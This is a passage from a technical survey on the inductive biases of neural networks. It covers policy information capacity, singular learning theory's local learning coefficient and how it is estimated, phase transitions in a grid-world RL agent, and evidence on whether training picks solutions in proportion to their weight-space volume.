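| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 | 73.5 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −123.3 | −149.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76.0 | −81.4 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −939.5 |

In the two MountainCar tasks, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. In the version with three discrete actions, most random networks never reach the top, so they get the same minimum score of −200. Small changes to their weights usually don't raise the score, which leaves a learning algorithm with no improvement to follow. In most of the other tasks, the scores rise smoothly from the worst networks to the best, so gradual learning should be possible.

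Networks without thresholds did better on most of the tasks, which surprised Oller and colleagues. In the discrete version of MountainCar, thresholds lowered the score reached by the top 0.1% of networks to the minimum of −200 for all three architectures. A possible reason is that thresholds make constant functions more likely, as they did for perceptrons, and a car that always pushes in the same direction never builds up enough speed to leave the valley.

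### Policy information capacity

A return that varies from one episode to the next may reflect differences between policies or only luck. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, separate the two with the mutual information between a policy's weights w and its return R:

I(R; w) = H(R) − E_w[H(R | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. The first term is the entropy of the return when both the weights and the episode are random. The second is the entropy that remains once the weights are known, averaged over all weights. Suppose half of all weight settings always earn 1 and the other half always earn 0. The return then has an entropy of one bit, none of which remains once the weights are known, so the capacity is one bit. If every setting instead earns 1 or 0 with equal probability in each episode, the overall distribution of returns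 is the same, but the capacity is zero because knowing the weights does not help predict the return.

The measure does not distinguish between policies that differ in how well they succeed and policies that differ only in how badly they fail. Furuta and colleagues also define policy-optimal information capacity, which replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether an episode was optimal. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible return. The temperature η determines how quickly this probability falls as the return decreases, and Furuta and colleagues choose the η that maximizes the capacity.

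They estimated both measures on 12 control tasks, using 56,000 random networks of various designs and 1,000 episodes for each network. The policy-optimal version had a correlation of 0.81 with the average scores of many trained reinforcement learning agents, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the returns and −0.35 for their entropy. The original measure predicted the trained agents' scores less well, but it did better at predicting the average score of the random networks, with a correlation of 0.40.

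Average scores under random guessing correlated only 0.14 with the trained agents' scores, so a task on which random policies do well isn't necessarily easy for learning algorithms. Twelve tasks are also a small sample for judging any of these correlations. But in a separate test with 16 reward functions on two goal-reaching tasks, both capacity measures were higher for reward functions that made learning easier.

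Both measures depend on the distribution from which the weights are drawn. Furuta and colleagues regard this as the measures' main limitation, because training can move the weights into regions where the policies respond differently. For instance, randomly perturbing a pretrained model's weights can give very different results from drawing random initial weights.

### Simple functions and simple behaviour

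For an agent, K(f) measures the complexity of the policy alone. The policy and environment together determine the probability of every trajectory, so describing the distribution over trajectories can't take much longer than describing the two combined. A simple policy in a simple environment therefore produces a simple distribution over trajectories, although a single trajectory may look irregular if the policy or environment is random.

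A complex policy can produce a simple path. A mouse may walk straight to the top-left corner from its usual starting point, yet have a policy that takes a long list to describe because it assigns an arbitrary action to each cell the mouse never visits. The complexity of a policy also depends on what the agent observes. "Go to the cheese" is a short rule if the network receives the cheese's coordinates, but a network that receives an image has to find the cheese first.

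A simple policy isn't necessarily a good one either. Always pushing right is about as simple as a policy can be, and it fails at both CartPole and MountainCar, while some policies that solve CartPole need only eight weights. Oller et al. and Furuta et al. recorded returns but not description lengths, so their results can't show whether the policies that random weights produce most often also produce simple behaviour.

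In principle, the bound could apply directly to trajectories, since the map from weights to trajectories is also many-to-one. But the whole map, including the environment, would need a short description. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* explains that without this condition, the map could determine the output pattern more than the inputs do. In a maze with intricate walls, for example, even an agent with a simple policy, such as keeping the wall on its left, may follow a complicated path.

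## How the local shape of the loss favours some solutions

Counting random draws of the weights measures how much of the whole weight space gives a behaviour. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, describes the region around a single solution instead. It gives a formula for how fast the volume of nearly-as-good weights in that region shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller, and for how much this affects which solution a Bayesian learner prefers.

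### How volume shrinks with the tolerance

For two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, the losses a² + b² and (ab)² both have a minimum of zero at the origin. If any weights with a loss of at most c are good enough, then under the first loss these weights fill a disc of radius √c, which covers πc/4 of the square of possible weights. Under the second, they fill the band |ab| ≤ √c around the two axes, which covers √c(1 + ln(1/√c)) of the square.

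| Tolerance c | Share of weights for a² + b² | Share of weights for (ab)² |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 7.9 × 10^−5 | 0.056 |
| 10^−6 | 7.9 × 10^−7 | 0.0079 |

Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the band by a factor of only about 7.

Watanabe found the general law behind such cases, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the surroundings of a single solution w* in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Let V(c) be the volume of weights near w* whose loss is within c of the loss at w*. As c approaches zero,

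V(c) ≈ k · c^λ · (ln(1/c))^(m−1)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is the multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1. The band has λ = ½ and, at the origin, m = 2, which accounts for the extra logarithm.

The LLC, λ, is also about the number of extra bits needed to specify good enough weights when a small loss tolerance is halved, because halving it multiplies the volume of those weights by about 2^(−λ). If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is d/2, where d is the number of weights. Degeneracy lowers λ. For example, the loss (ab²)² has two weights, but its λ at the origin is ¼ instead of 1.

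Two policies from the earlier example show what the LLC leaves out. Stepping right half the time requires ab = 0, and stepping right about 62% of the time requires ab = ½. The loss (ab)² is zero along the two crossing axes, while (ab − ½)² is zero along a smooth hyperbola. Both have an LLC of ½, and only their multiplicities differ. In the earlier calculation, the band around the axes had an eightfold advantage at a tolerance of 10^−4. This advantage grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks, reaching about elevenfold at 10^−6.

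Unlike curvature, the LLC does not depend on how a network scales its weights. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) from the earlier rescaling example differ greatly in curvature under the loss (ab − 1)², but both have an LLC of ½. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of the weights that preserves the loss also preserves the LLC. The proof relies on the limit of small c, and the volume can still change at any fixed tolerance.

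### When a worse solution wins

Suppose a Bayesian learner has seen n examples, and L_n(w) is the average loss per example, so that the total loss is nL_n(w). The posterior probability of a region U of weight space is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫_U exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior density. The free energy of the region is F(U) = −log Z(U), with the natural logarithm, so a region with lower free energy is more probable.

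Two quantities determine the integral when n is large. The best weights in the region, w*, contribute a factor of exp(−nL_n(w*)). Weights whose average loss exceeds this minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential suppresses them. What remains is the volume of weights within about 1/n of the minimum, which is roughly (1/n)^λ. Taking the logarithm gives

F(U) ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n

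The next term is −(m − 1) log log n. The prior affects only terms that stay bounded as n grows.

Now compare a simple solution with a complex one. The simple solution has a loss that is higher by δL per example, and an LLC that is lower by δλ. Its free energy minus that of the complex solution is

n · δL − δλ · log n

The first term grows faster than the second, so the complex solution eventually wins. Until then the simple one is more probable, in spite of its higher loss. The switch comes at the critical sample size n*, which satisfies

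n*/log n* = δλ/δL

For example, if δL is 0.01 and δλ is 5, then n*/log n* is 500 and n* is about 4,170. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is about 40 billion times as probable as the complex one. With 4,000, it is still four times as probable. With 5,000, the complex solution is about 1,700 times as probable as the simple one, so almost all the probability moves from one solution to the other within a narrow range of n. If the gap in loss were ten times smaller, the switch would come at about 54,500 examples. These figures ignore the smaller terms, which can matter. Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior can delay or remove such a switch.

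If the two solutions have exactly the same loss, δL is zero and there is no critical sample size. The odds in favour of the solution with the lower LLC then grow as n^δλ, so more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference. This applies to two policies that earn the same reward in training but pursue different goals.

### Simple for which network?

The weights of a solution with a low LLC can vary a lot without raising the loss much, but the function they compute need not be simple in any ordinary sense. This is the central point of Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). With little data, a learner's predictions depend on its prior over weights and on its parameter-function map, which determines how many weight settings produce each function. Skalse argues that the theory abstracts away from both, so it cannot explain why neural networks in particular,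 among overparameterized models, tend to generalize well.

The critique offers a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials:

f(x) = w₁ + w₂w₃x + w₄w₅w₆x² + w₇w₈w₉w₁₀x³ + w₁₁w₁₂w₁₃w₁₄w₁₅x⁴

The only data point is x = 1 with the answer 1, which both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit. Skalse argues that the model is biased towards x⁴ over simpler polynomials because the weights can move in more directions around it without changing the function, but the calculation doesn't support this. Given enough data to determine the polynomial, each of its five coefficients adds ½ to the LLC whether or not the coefficient is zero, just as (ab)² and (ab − ½)² both have an LLC of ½. Every polynomial in the model therefore has an LLC of 5/2, and the multiplicity favours the constant.

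The objection survives its example, however. In reply to Skalse, Lau and colleagues constructed a cleaner case with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is ½ for the simple function and 1/16 for the table. If the squared difference between the two functions averages 1, then at a tolerance of 10^−4 about 56% of all values of w are good enough for the table, compared with about 0.13% for the simple function. This learner is therefore strongly biased towards the complicated answer. Lau and colleagues conclude that the LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular model to represent, and that a preference for low LLC would not by itself explain the simplicity bias of neural networks.

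In the discussion below Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with far more weights than data can generalize at all, which Murfet thinks the theory comes close to resolving. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, which existing results are far from explaining. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet and Skalse also agreed that some popular accounts of the theory had given readers the impression that it had solved the second puzzle.

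There are reasons to expect the two kinds of simplicity to go together in neural networks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if a network with four hidden units learns data generated by a network with three, the fourth unit is redundant, and the freedom in its weights lowers the LLC. Lau and colleagues add that a network's weights are more like a program's source code than a dial that blends two ready-made functions. Skalse accepts that a low LLC almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, but argues that the evidence must come from studying the parameter-function map, as in the counts of random functions by Valle Pérez and colleagues. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam replied that such work is also learning theory for singular models and could well bound the LLC.

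A separate dispute is about the theorems' reliance on the limit of infinite data. Skalse doubts that the points where valleys of low loss cross will dominate the posterior in practice. The band |ab| ≤ √c illustrates how slowly they come to dominate as the tolerance c shrinks. The share of the band's area where both weights are smaller than 0.1 in size is only 18% at c = 10^−4, and rises to 69% at c = 10^−12, which corresponds to about a trillion examples.

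Real losses may also be only nearly degenerate. Adding 10^−10 (a² + b²) to the loss (ab)² raises the LLC at the origin from ½ to 1, yet the volume of parameters within a tolerance of 10^−6 hardly changes. The online post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory's exact result needs an exact singularity, and that its errors at finite data can be very large in a model with many weights. Murfet considers it an empirical question how useful the limit is. In a small model where researchers could check it, the free energy formula worked surprisingly well with little data, but nobody yet knows whether that extends to large language models.

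### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can calculate the LLC of an ordinary trained network exactly, so researchers estimate it by adding noise. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starts at the trained weights w* and repeats a step with three parts: a small move down the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and a random nudge. The nudges drive the loss up and the gradient drives it down. Once the two balance, the estimate is

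λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) during sampling − L_n(w*))

with β usually set to 1/log n.

The formula follows from how volume scales. The sampler should visit weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)). If the volume of weights whose loss is within t of the minimum grows as t^λ, the amount of weight space at excess loss t grows as t^(λ−1), and the average of t under these two factors is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ recovers λ. For example, with nβ = 1,000, the sampler should raise the loss a² + b² by 0.001 on average. In a more degenerate landscape, the loss rises less because many of the nudges go in directions that don't change it.

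Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply weight matrices. A formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the lowest LLC among the perfect solutions of such a network, and the estimates were close to this value in networks with up to 100 million weights. The researchers then estimated the LLC of a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose true LLC is unknown. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimate and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Training settings can therefore influence which of many perfect solutions SGD finds, and the LLC can distinguish between solutions with the same training loss.

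The estimates depend on careful tuning of the sampler. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler does not spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the numbers become unstable and the estimate is too high or meaningless. A strong pull towards w* hides the effect of the loss's shape, while a weak one lets the sampler move into a region with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows a sampler dropping from one type of solution to a better one in this way. That paper treats the estimates as valid for ranking solutions by their degeneracy, but warns that the correct absolute value can be hard to obtain.

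These problems persist. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), sampler settings carried over from another network gave an LLC estimate of 157 ± 57 for a whole small network. Sampling only one block of its layers gave a much steadier 147 ± 2. For a single dead unit, which no longer affects the output, the estimate was negative, and no choice of settings fixed it.

Existing proofs that the sampler converges assume that the gradient of the loss does not grow too fast far from the minimum, but Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show in *From Global to Local* that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. They therefore used such networks to build a benchmark with exact LLCs for both highly degenerate and less degenerate solutions. The standard sampler was accurate at the less degenerate solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the highly degenerate ones. Samplers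 that adapt the step size to each weight did better overall and ranked solutions more reliably, although they overestimated the LLC at the less degenerate solutions. These errors are a problem because they depend on degeneracy, and the LLC is meant to compare solutions that differ in it. The standard sampler could also return plausible but wrong values without warning, whereas the best adaptive sampler failed conspicuously when its steps were too large.

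### From loss to regret

In supervised learning each example has a correct answer, and the loss measures how improbable the network thought it was. An agent has only rewards. Elliott and colleagues bridge the gap with a principle from control theory that assigns a probability proportional to exp(−cost). With regret as the cost, the posterior over weights becomes

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nG_n(w)) φ(w)

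where n is the number of trajectories and G_n(w) is an estimate of the regret of the policy with weights w.

Computing that estimate takes some care, because the trajectories come from policies with other weights, such as earlier versions of the same agent. Let trajectory τᵢ come from the policy with weights wᵢ, and let g(τᵢ) be the best expected return from its starting state minus the return it actually earned. The estimate is

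G_n(w) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [q_w(τᵢ)/q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] g(τᵢ)

The ratio in brackets gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one did. The environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and leave only the action probabilities. If the old policy took each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the new one would take each with probability 0.9, the trajectory gets a weight of 0.81/0.25 = 3.24. This method is importance sampling, and its estimates average to the true regret over many samples.

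The main theorem carries the free energy formula over to this posterior. In a small neighbourhood U of a policy with the lowest possible regret,

F(U) = nG_n(w*) + λ log n + smaller terms

where λ now comes from the geometry of the regret. The argument about critical sample sizes carries over too, with the gap in regret in place of the gap in loss. A simple policy with a higher regret can therefore be more probable than an optimal one until the agent has seen enough trajectories.

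The theorem assumes that no trajectory the agent could experience earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. Chance can easily violate this assumption. If a slot machine pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, the best expected return is 0.5, but a lucky player earns 1. Deterministic environments satisfy the assumption as long as some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy, because for any possible trajectory, some policy could produce it every time. Under the assumption, the regret g(τ) is never negative, so an optimal policy, whose average regret is zero, must have zero regret on every trajectory. With the slot machine, wins have negative regret and losses have positive regret, so the average can be zero even though the individual regrets are not, and the proof fails.

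The theorem has two further conditions. For policies that are only locally optimal, it requires a bound on the variance of the regret estimate, which has to be checked case by case. Comparisons between a mediocre policy and an optimal one depend on that check. The action probabilities must also be analytic functions of the weights, meaning that power series can describe them locally. Networks with sigmoid units meet this condition, but the network in the experiment below uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero.

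### Stages in a grid world

Elliott and colleagues looked for the predicted trade-off in the mouse-and-cheese game. The grid measures 13 × 13 cells, including a border of walls. The cheese is in a random cell in a share α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. A 15-layer convolutional network takes the whole grid as input and chooses among four moves. The researchers trained it for about 8,100 updates and five billion moves with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed them. The game has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate every policy's regret exactly.

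The policies did not improve steadily. Regret stayed nearly constant for long periods and then fell quickly, and most of the plateaus matched one of a few kinds of behaviour:

- **Phase 1:** the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are.
- **Phase 2a:** the mouse takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and ignores the cheese.
- **Phase 2b:** the mouse heads for the corner but takes a path through the cheese if there is one.
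- **Phase 3:** the mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

A computer assigned policies to phases by measuring how far their action probabilities were from each pattern.

The LLC estimates come from 25 runs. In these runs, α was 0.6, so the cheese was in the corner in about 40% of episodes, and the discount factor γ was 0.98, so each extra step multiplied the reward by 0.98. All three main phases appeared in 23 of the runs.

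| Phase | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 6 |
| 2b | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | 329 | 85 |

The estimate rose rapidly at each transition as the regret fell. The policies went from simple ones with high regret to complex ones with low regret, as the theory predicts.

The absolute values should be treated with caution. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, so by the formula for the estimate, an LLC of 329 means that the noise raised the regret by about 0.33 on average. This is a large loss in a game where no policy can earn more than 1, and it is far from the limit of small tolerances that defines the LLC. The estimates may also reflect an artefact. If the noise reduced every policy to the same poor level, each estimate would be 1,000 times the return that the policy lost, and it would rise whenever the regret fell. Elliott and colleagues list this kind of sampling as a pitfall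 to avoid when choosing the settings. They also tested whether regret and LLC are linearly related across the three phases, and rejected this at p = 0.0001. The estimates therefore contain some information beyond the return, though the test doesn't show that they are close to the true LLCs.

Phase 3, the last phase, gives better evidence. In every run, the LLC estimate gradually fell while the policy and its regret barely changed. The network was moving through weights that gave nearly the same behaviour, towards settings where noise in the weights raised the loss less. This directly shows the many-to-one map from weights to policies, and that training can keep changing a network after its behaviour has settled. The norm of the weights followed a different pattern, rising steadily throughout training from about 70 to 77. But the sampler's noise has a fixed size, so larger weights might make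 a network look slightly more degenerate than it is, which could account for part of the fall in the LLC estimate.

Whether a run passed through phase 2b depended on the game. Elliott and colleagues also trained 14 or 15 networks for each of twelve combinations of α and γ. With γ = 0.99, the runs went straight from phase 1 to phase 3 when the cheese was in the corner in only 40% or 30% of episodes. With γ = 0.98, some runs skipped phase 2b at 30%. The gaps in regret may explain this. When the discount factor is close to 1, delay reduces the return only slightly, so the direct route to the corner in phase 2b is hardly better than the random steps of phase 1. A policy also gains more by following the cheese when the cheese is elsewhere more often. At the extremes, a network trained with the cheese only in the corner never learns to look for it elsewhere, and favouring the corner brings no benefit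 when the cheese is placed at random.

For the runs that did enter phase 2b, the formula −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ) predicts the timing of the transition, in updates, to within about 9%. For α = 0.6, it gives about 740 updates at γ = 0.97 and 990 at γ = 0.98. The researchers fitted the formula to the results and did not derive it from the critical sample size, so it describes the transitions but does not test the theory's numbers.

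They also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret in these episodes, so they can't be distinguished by performance. But the estimate often showed a spike or a sudden change of slope when a network passed from one phase to the other. This suggests that the local geometry of the weights may reflect a difference that doesn't appear in the reward. The signal was much noisier than in the main experiment, both within and between runs, and nobody could yet rely on it to tell which goal a given network has.

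### From the posterior to gradient descent

The theorems describe a Bayesian posterior, but the mouse learned by gradient descent. The two are linked because following the gradient of G_n gives a version of REINFORCE that learns from older trajectories. Even with this shared objective, they may end up at different weights. A posterior can shift its probability to a distant region as soon as the data favour it, whereas gradient descent has to move through the weights in between and can get stuck. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relationship an open problem. To apply the formula to training, they use a working analogy in which n is the number of trajectories the agent has seen so far.

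Researchers disagree about how much the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling matters. Skalse, who criticizes the theory on other grounds, does not count this difference against it, because experiments have found the two to be quite similar. Murfet thinks the difference is larger than Skalse does. Another participant in their discussion pointed out that networks learning modular addition sometimes memorize the answers even though a general solution exists, and argued that no one can explain this without treating training and sampling as very different processes. Scherlis and Belrose, who measure volume at a finite tolerance instead of how fast it shrinks, think training probably does not sample strictly from the posterior. In their analysis, the mismatch appears even within a single basin.

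The staircases in the grid experiment do not settle whether simple and complex solutions compete during training, because other accounts also predict plateaus followed by sudden improvement. In one account, which Lau and colleagues mention, gradient descent moves between saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum, and learns one part of the task with each move. Complexity could then rise at every step because the network has learned more, without any such competition. A sharper test would use measured gaps in regret and LLC to predict when each transition happens, then check the predictions against training runs with different amounts of data.

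## Whether training picks solutions in proportion to their volume

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may choose differently. To compare the two, Scherlis and Belrose split the chance that training ends in a region A of weight space into two factors. One is the region's volume μ(A) under the initialization distribution. The other, written here as ρ(A), is the average factor by which training raises the probability of the weights in A above their starting value. For two regions with low training loss,

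log[P(A)/P(B)] = log[μ(A)/μ(B)] + log[ρ(A)/ρ(B)]

This equation holds for any training method. If A has 1,000 times the volume of B but training ends in A only 100 times as often as in B, then ρ is a tenth as large in A as in B, and volume still has the larger effect on the outcome. The versions of the volume hypothesis differ in their claims about the last term.

### What the hypothesis claims

The strong version is that training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior. If so, the last term is zero for any two regions with the same training loss, however small the regions are. Training should then produce each function as often as a method that draws weights at random and favours those with low loss.

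A loss with two directions shows why Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strong version. If it curves 100 times as steeply in one direction as in the other, the weights under the posterior spread about a tenth as far in the steep direction. Gradient descent without noise instead shrinks distances at a rate proportional to the curvature, so by the time the spread in the gentle direction has halved, the spread in the steep direction has shrunk by a factor of 2^100.

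Noise can correct this, but only if it is the right kind. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a posterior if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere in weight space. In practice, the noise is stronger in steeper directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) studies SGD with a constant step size, which approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the points it visits approximate samples from the posterior near that optimum. This result doesn't explain which of several distant optima SGD reaches.

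In the between-basins version, training can favour some weights over others within a basin, but the probability that it ends in a basin's low-loss region is proportional to the basin's volume. This version therefore predicts how often training finds each kind of solution, but not the exact weights. Scherlis and Belrose also propose a looser version, in which the last term can differ from zero but stays smaller than the volume term.

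### Guess-and-check

The simplest way to select by volume is guess-and-check, which draws weights at random until the network fits all the training data. If SGD consistently finds better solutions than guess-and-check, volume alone can't explain SGD's success.

Early evidence favoured the hypothesis. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if all 100 answers matched, so there were 2^100 possible functions. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process.

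A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples.

The match looks more remarkable than it is because there are so many possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent. Two methods with about the same error rate on each of the 100 images will therefore also agree on the probabilities of whole functions. The Gaussian process is also exact only for infinitely wide networks.

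In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) named the volume hypothesis and ran guess-and-check on actual networks. With few training examples, guess-and-check and another gradient-free method reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to SGD's initial weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With weights this large, a network has a very low loss as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, so the gradients almost vanish and learning stops early. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks from such weights on 16 images of zeros and sevens. These networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check hardly changed,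 because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class it picks.

Peleg and Hein found that widening the networks improved SGD but not guess-and-check, and did not change the chance that a random network fits the data. Chiang and colleagues, using a different normalization, had reported that width also improves guess-and-check among networks with similar normalized losses. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and made SGD either worse or no better, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

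These experiments used at most 32 training images and two classes. Labelling 32 images at random gets them all right with a probability of about one in four billion, and each further image halves that probability. Random networks do better, but the number that must be tried to find one that fits still grows exponentially with the number of images.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

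Instead of searching for solutions at random, one can start from a trained network and measure the volume around it. Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier with 11 gradient-based methods and two others. All 13 generalized far better than a linear model, which suggested that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimizer. They also devised the volume estimator that Scherlis and Belrose later improved. For a network with n weights, the basic version has four steps:

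1. Choose a random direction from the trained weights.
2. Find the distance r at which the KL divergence from the trained network reaches a threshold.
3. Raise r to the power n, because volume in n dimensions grows as the n-th power of the radius.
4. Average r^n over many directions and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

Scherlis and Belrose also weight the points along each line by the initialization distribution, which keeps the total finite.

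The average is correct in principle, but almost every sample falls far below it. For example, suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is 10^1000 times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has a component along every axis, so the line leaves the region at r ≈ 1.41, close to the short radius. Then r^1000 is about 10^150, which is too small by a factor of 10^850. The average reaches the true value only because of extremely rare directions that nearly avoid the short axes, and no practical sample will contain one.

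Preconditioning corrects for this by choosing flat directions more often and dividing out the resulting bias. In the example, it amounts to shrinking the long axes and stretching the short ones, each by a factor of 10. The volume stays the same, but the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 10, so any direction gives exactly 10^1000.

Nobody knows the axes of the region around a real network, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate them from the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimizer already stores. This average tends to be small in flat directions. Corrections are easy to compare because the probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k. If one correction gives a much larger volume than another, it is almost certainly closer to the truth.

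This corrected method produced the earlier estimate for Pythia 31M of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which is a factor of nearly 10^12 for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights. The volume shrank throughout training, as expected if the network's behaviour became more complex.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to the loss that rewarded bad answers on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was smaller even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks performed alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the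 losses on ordinary test images and on the separate set also diverged strongly.

The comparison supports the link between volume and generalization, but it doesn't show how often training would find either kind of solution. That depends on the combined volume of all similar solutions. It is also unclear how close the corrected estimates are to the true volumes. The estimates shrank with the KL threshold at the rate expected of a region with no flat directions, unlike the losses in studies of the local learning coefficient. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their use of KL divergence or the initialization distribution explains the difference.

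### Counting good and bad solutions

Measuring the combined volume of all solutions requires a way to count very rare weight settings. One method is the Wang–Landau algorithm (2001), which physicists use to count the states of a material at each energy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied it to a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral. Networks with very high test accuracy made up most of the volume of settings with zero training error.

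Pakman and colleagues applied the method to larger networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so volume is the number of weight settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The algorithm starts with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q) and repeatedly proposes flipping a few weights. It accepts a move to a new pair (A′, Q′) with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor f.

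At first the walk often visits pairs with many settings, so their estimates grow and the walk moves on to rarer pairs. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and continues. By the time f is almost 1, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes exchanged settings. The longest computation took 645 hours.

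For settings that fit all the training images, g peaks sharply at one test accuracy, and guess-and-check would almost certainly end close to it. The table compares this accuracy (left in each cell) with the average accuracy from full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step. The base network has 75,958 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

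| Dataset and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST digits, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST digits, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
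| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the base network on handwritten digits, gradient descent's lead fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that volume explains more as data increase. But the lead never disappeared, and for the deeper network on digits it grew again, from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

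We would expect the gap between any two methods to shrink as both approach 100% accuracy. On digits, the ratio of their errors grew. Random solutions of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times with 300 and 2.2 times with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. By this measure, only the Fashion-MNIST results clearly support the idea that volume becomes the main influence on which solution training picks as data increase.

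Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. They used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes for networks with continuous weights on four tasks. They report in the 2026 published version that the solutions filling most of the low-loss volume generally did better than those found by SGD, especially in narrow networks.

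Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the amount of data, since Yang and colleagues trained their networks on more examples. Width may matter too, because in one case that Yang and colleagues studied, the high-volume solutions lost their advantage once the network was wide enough.

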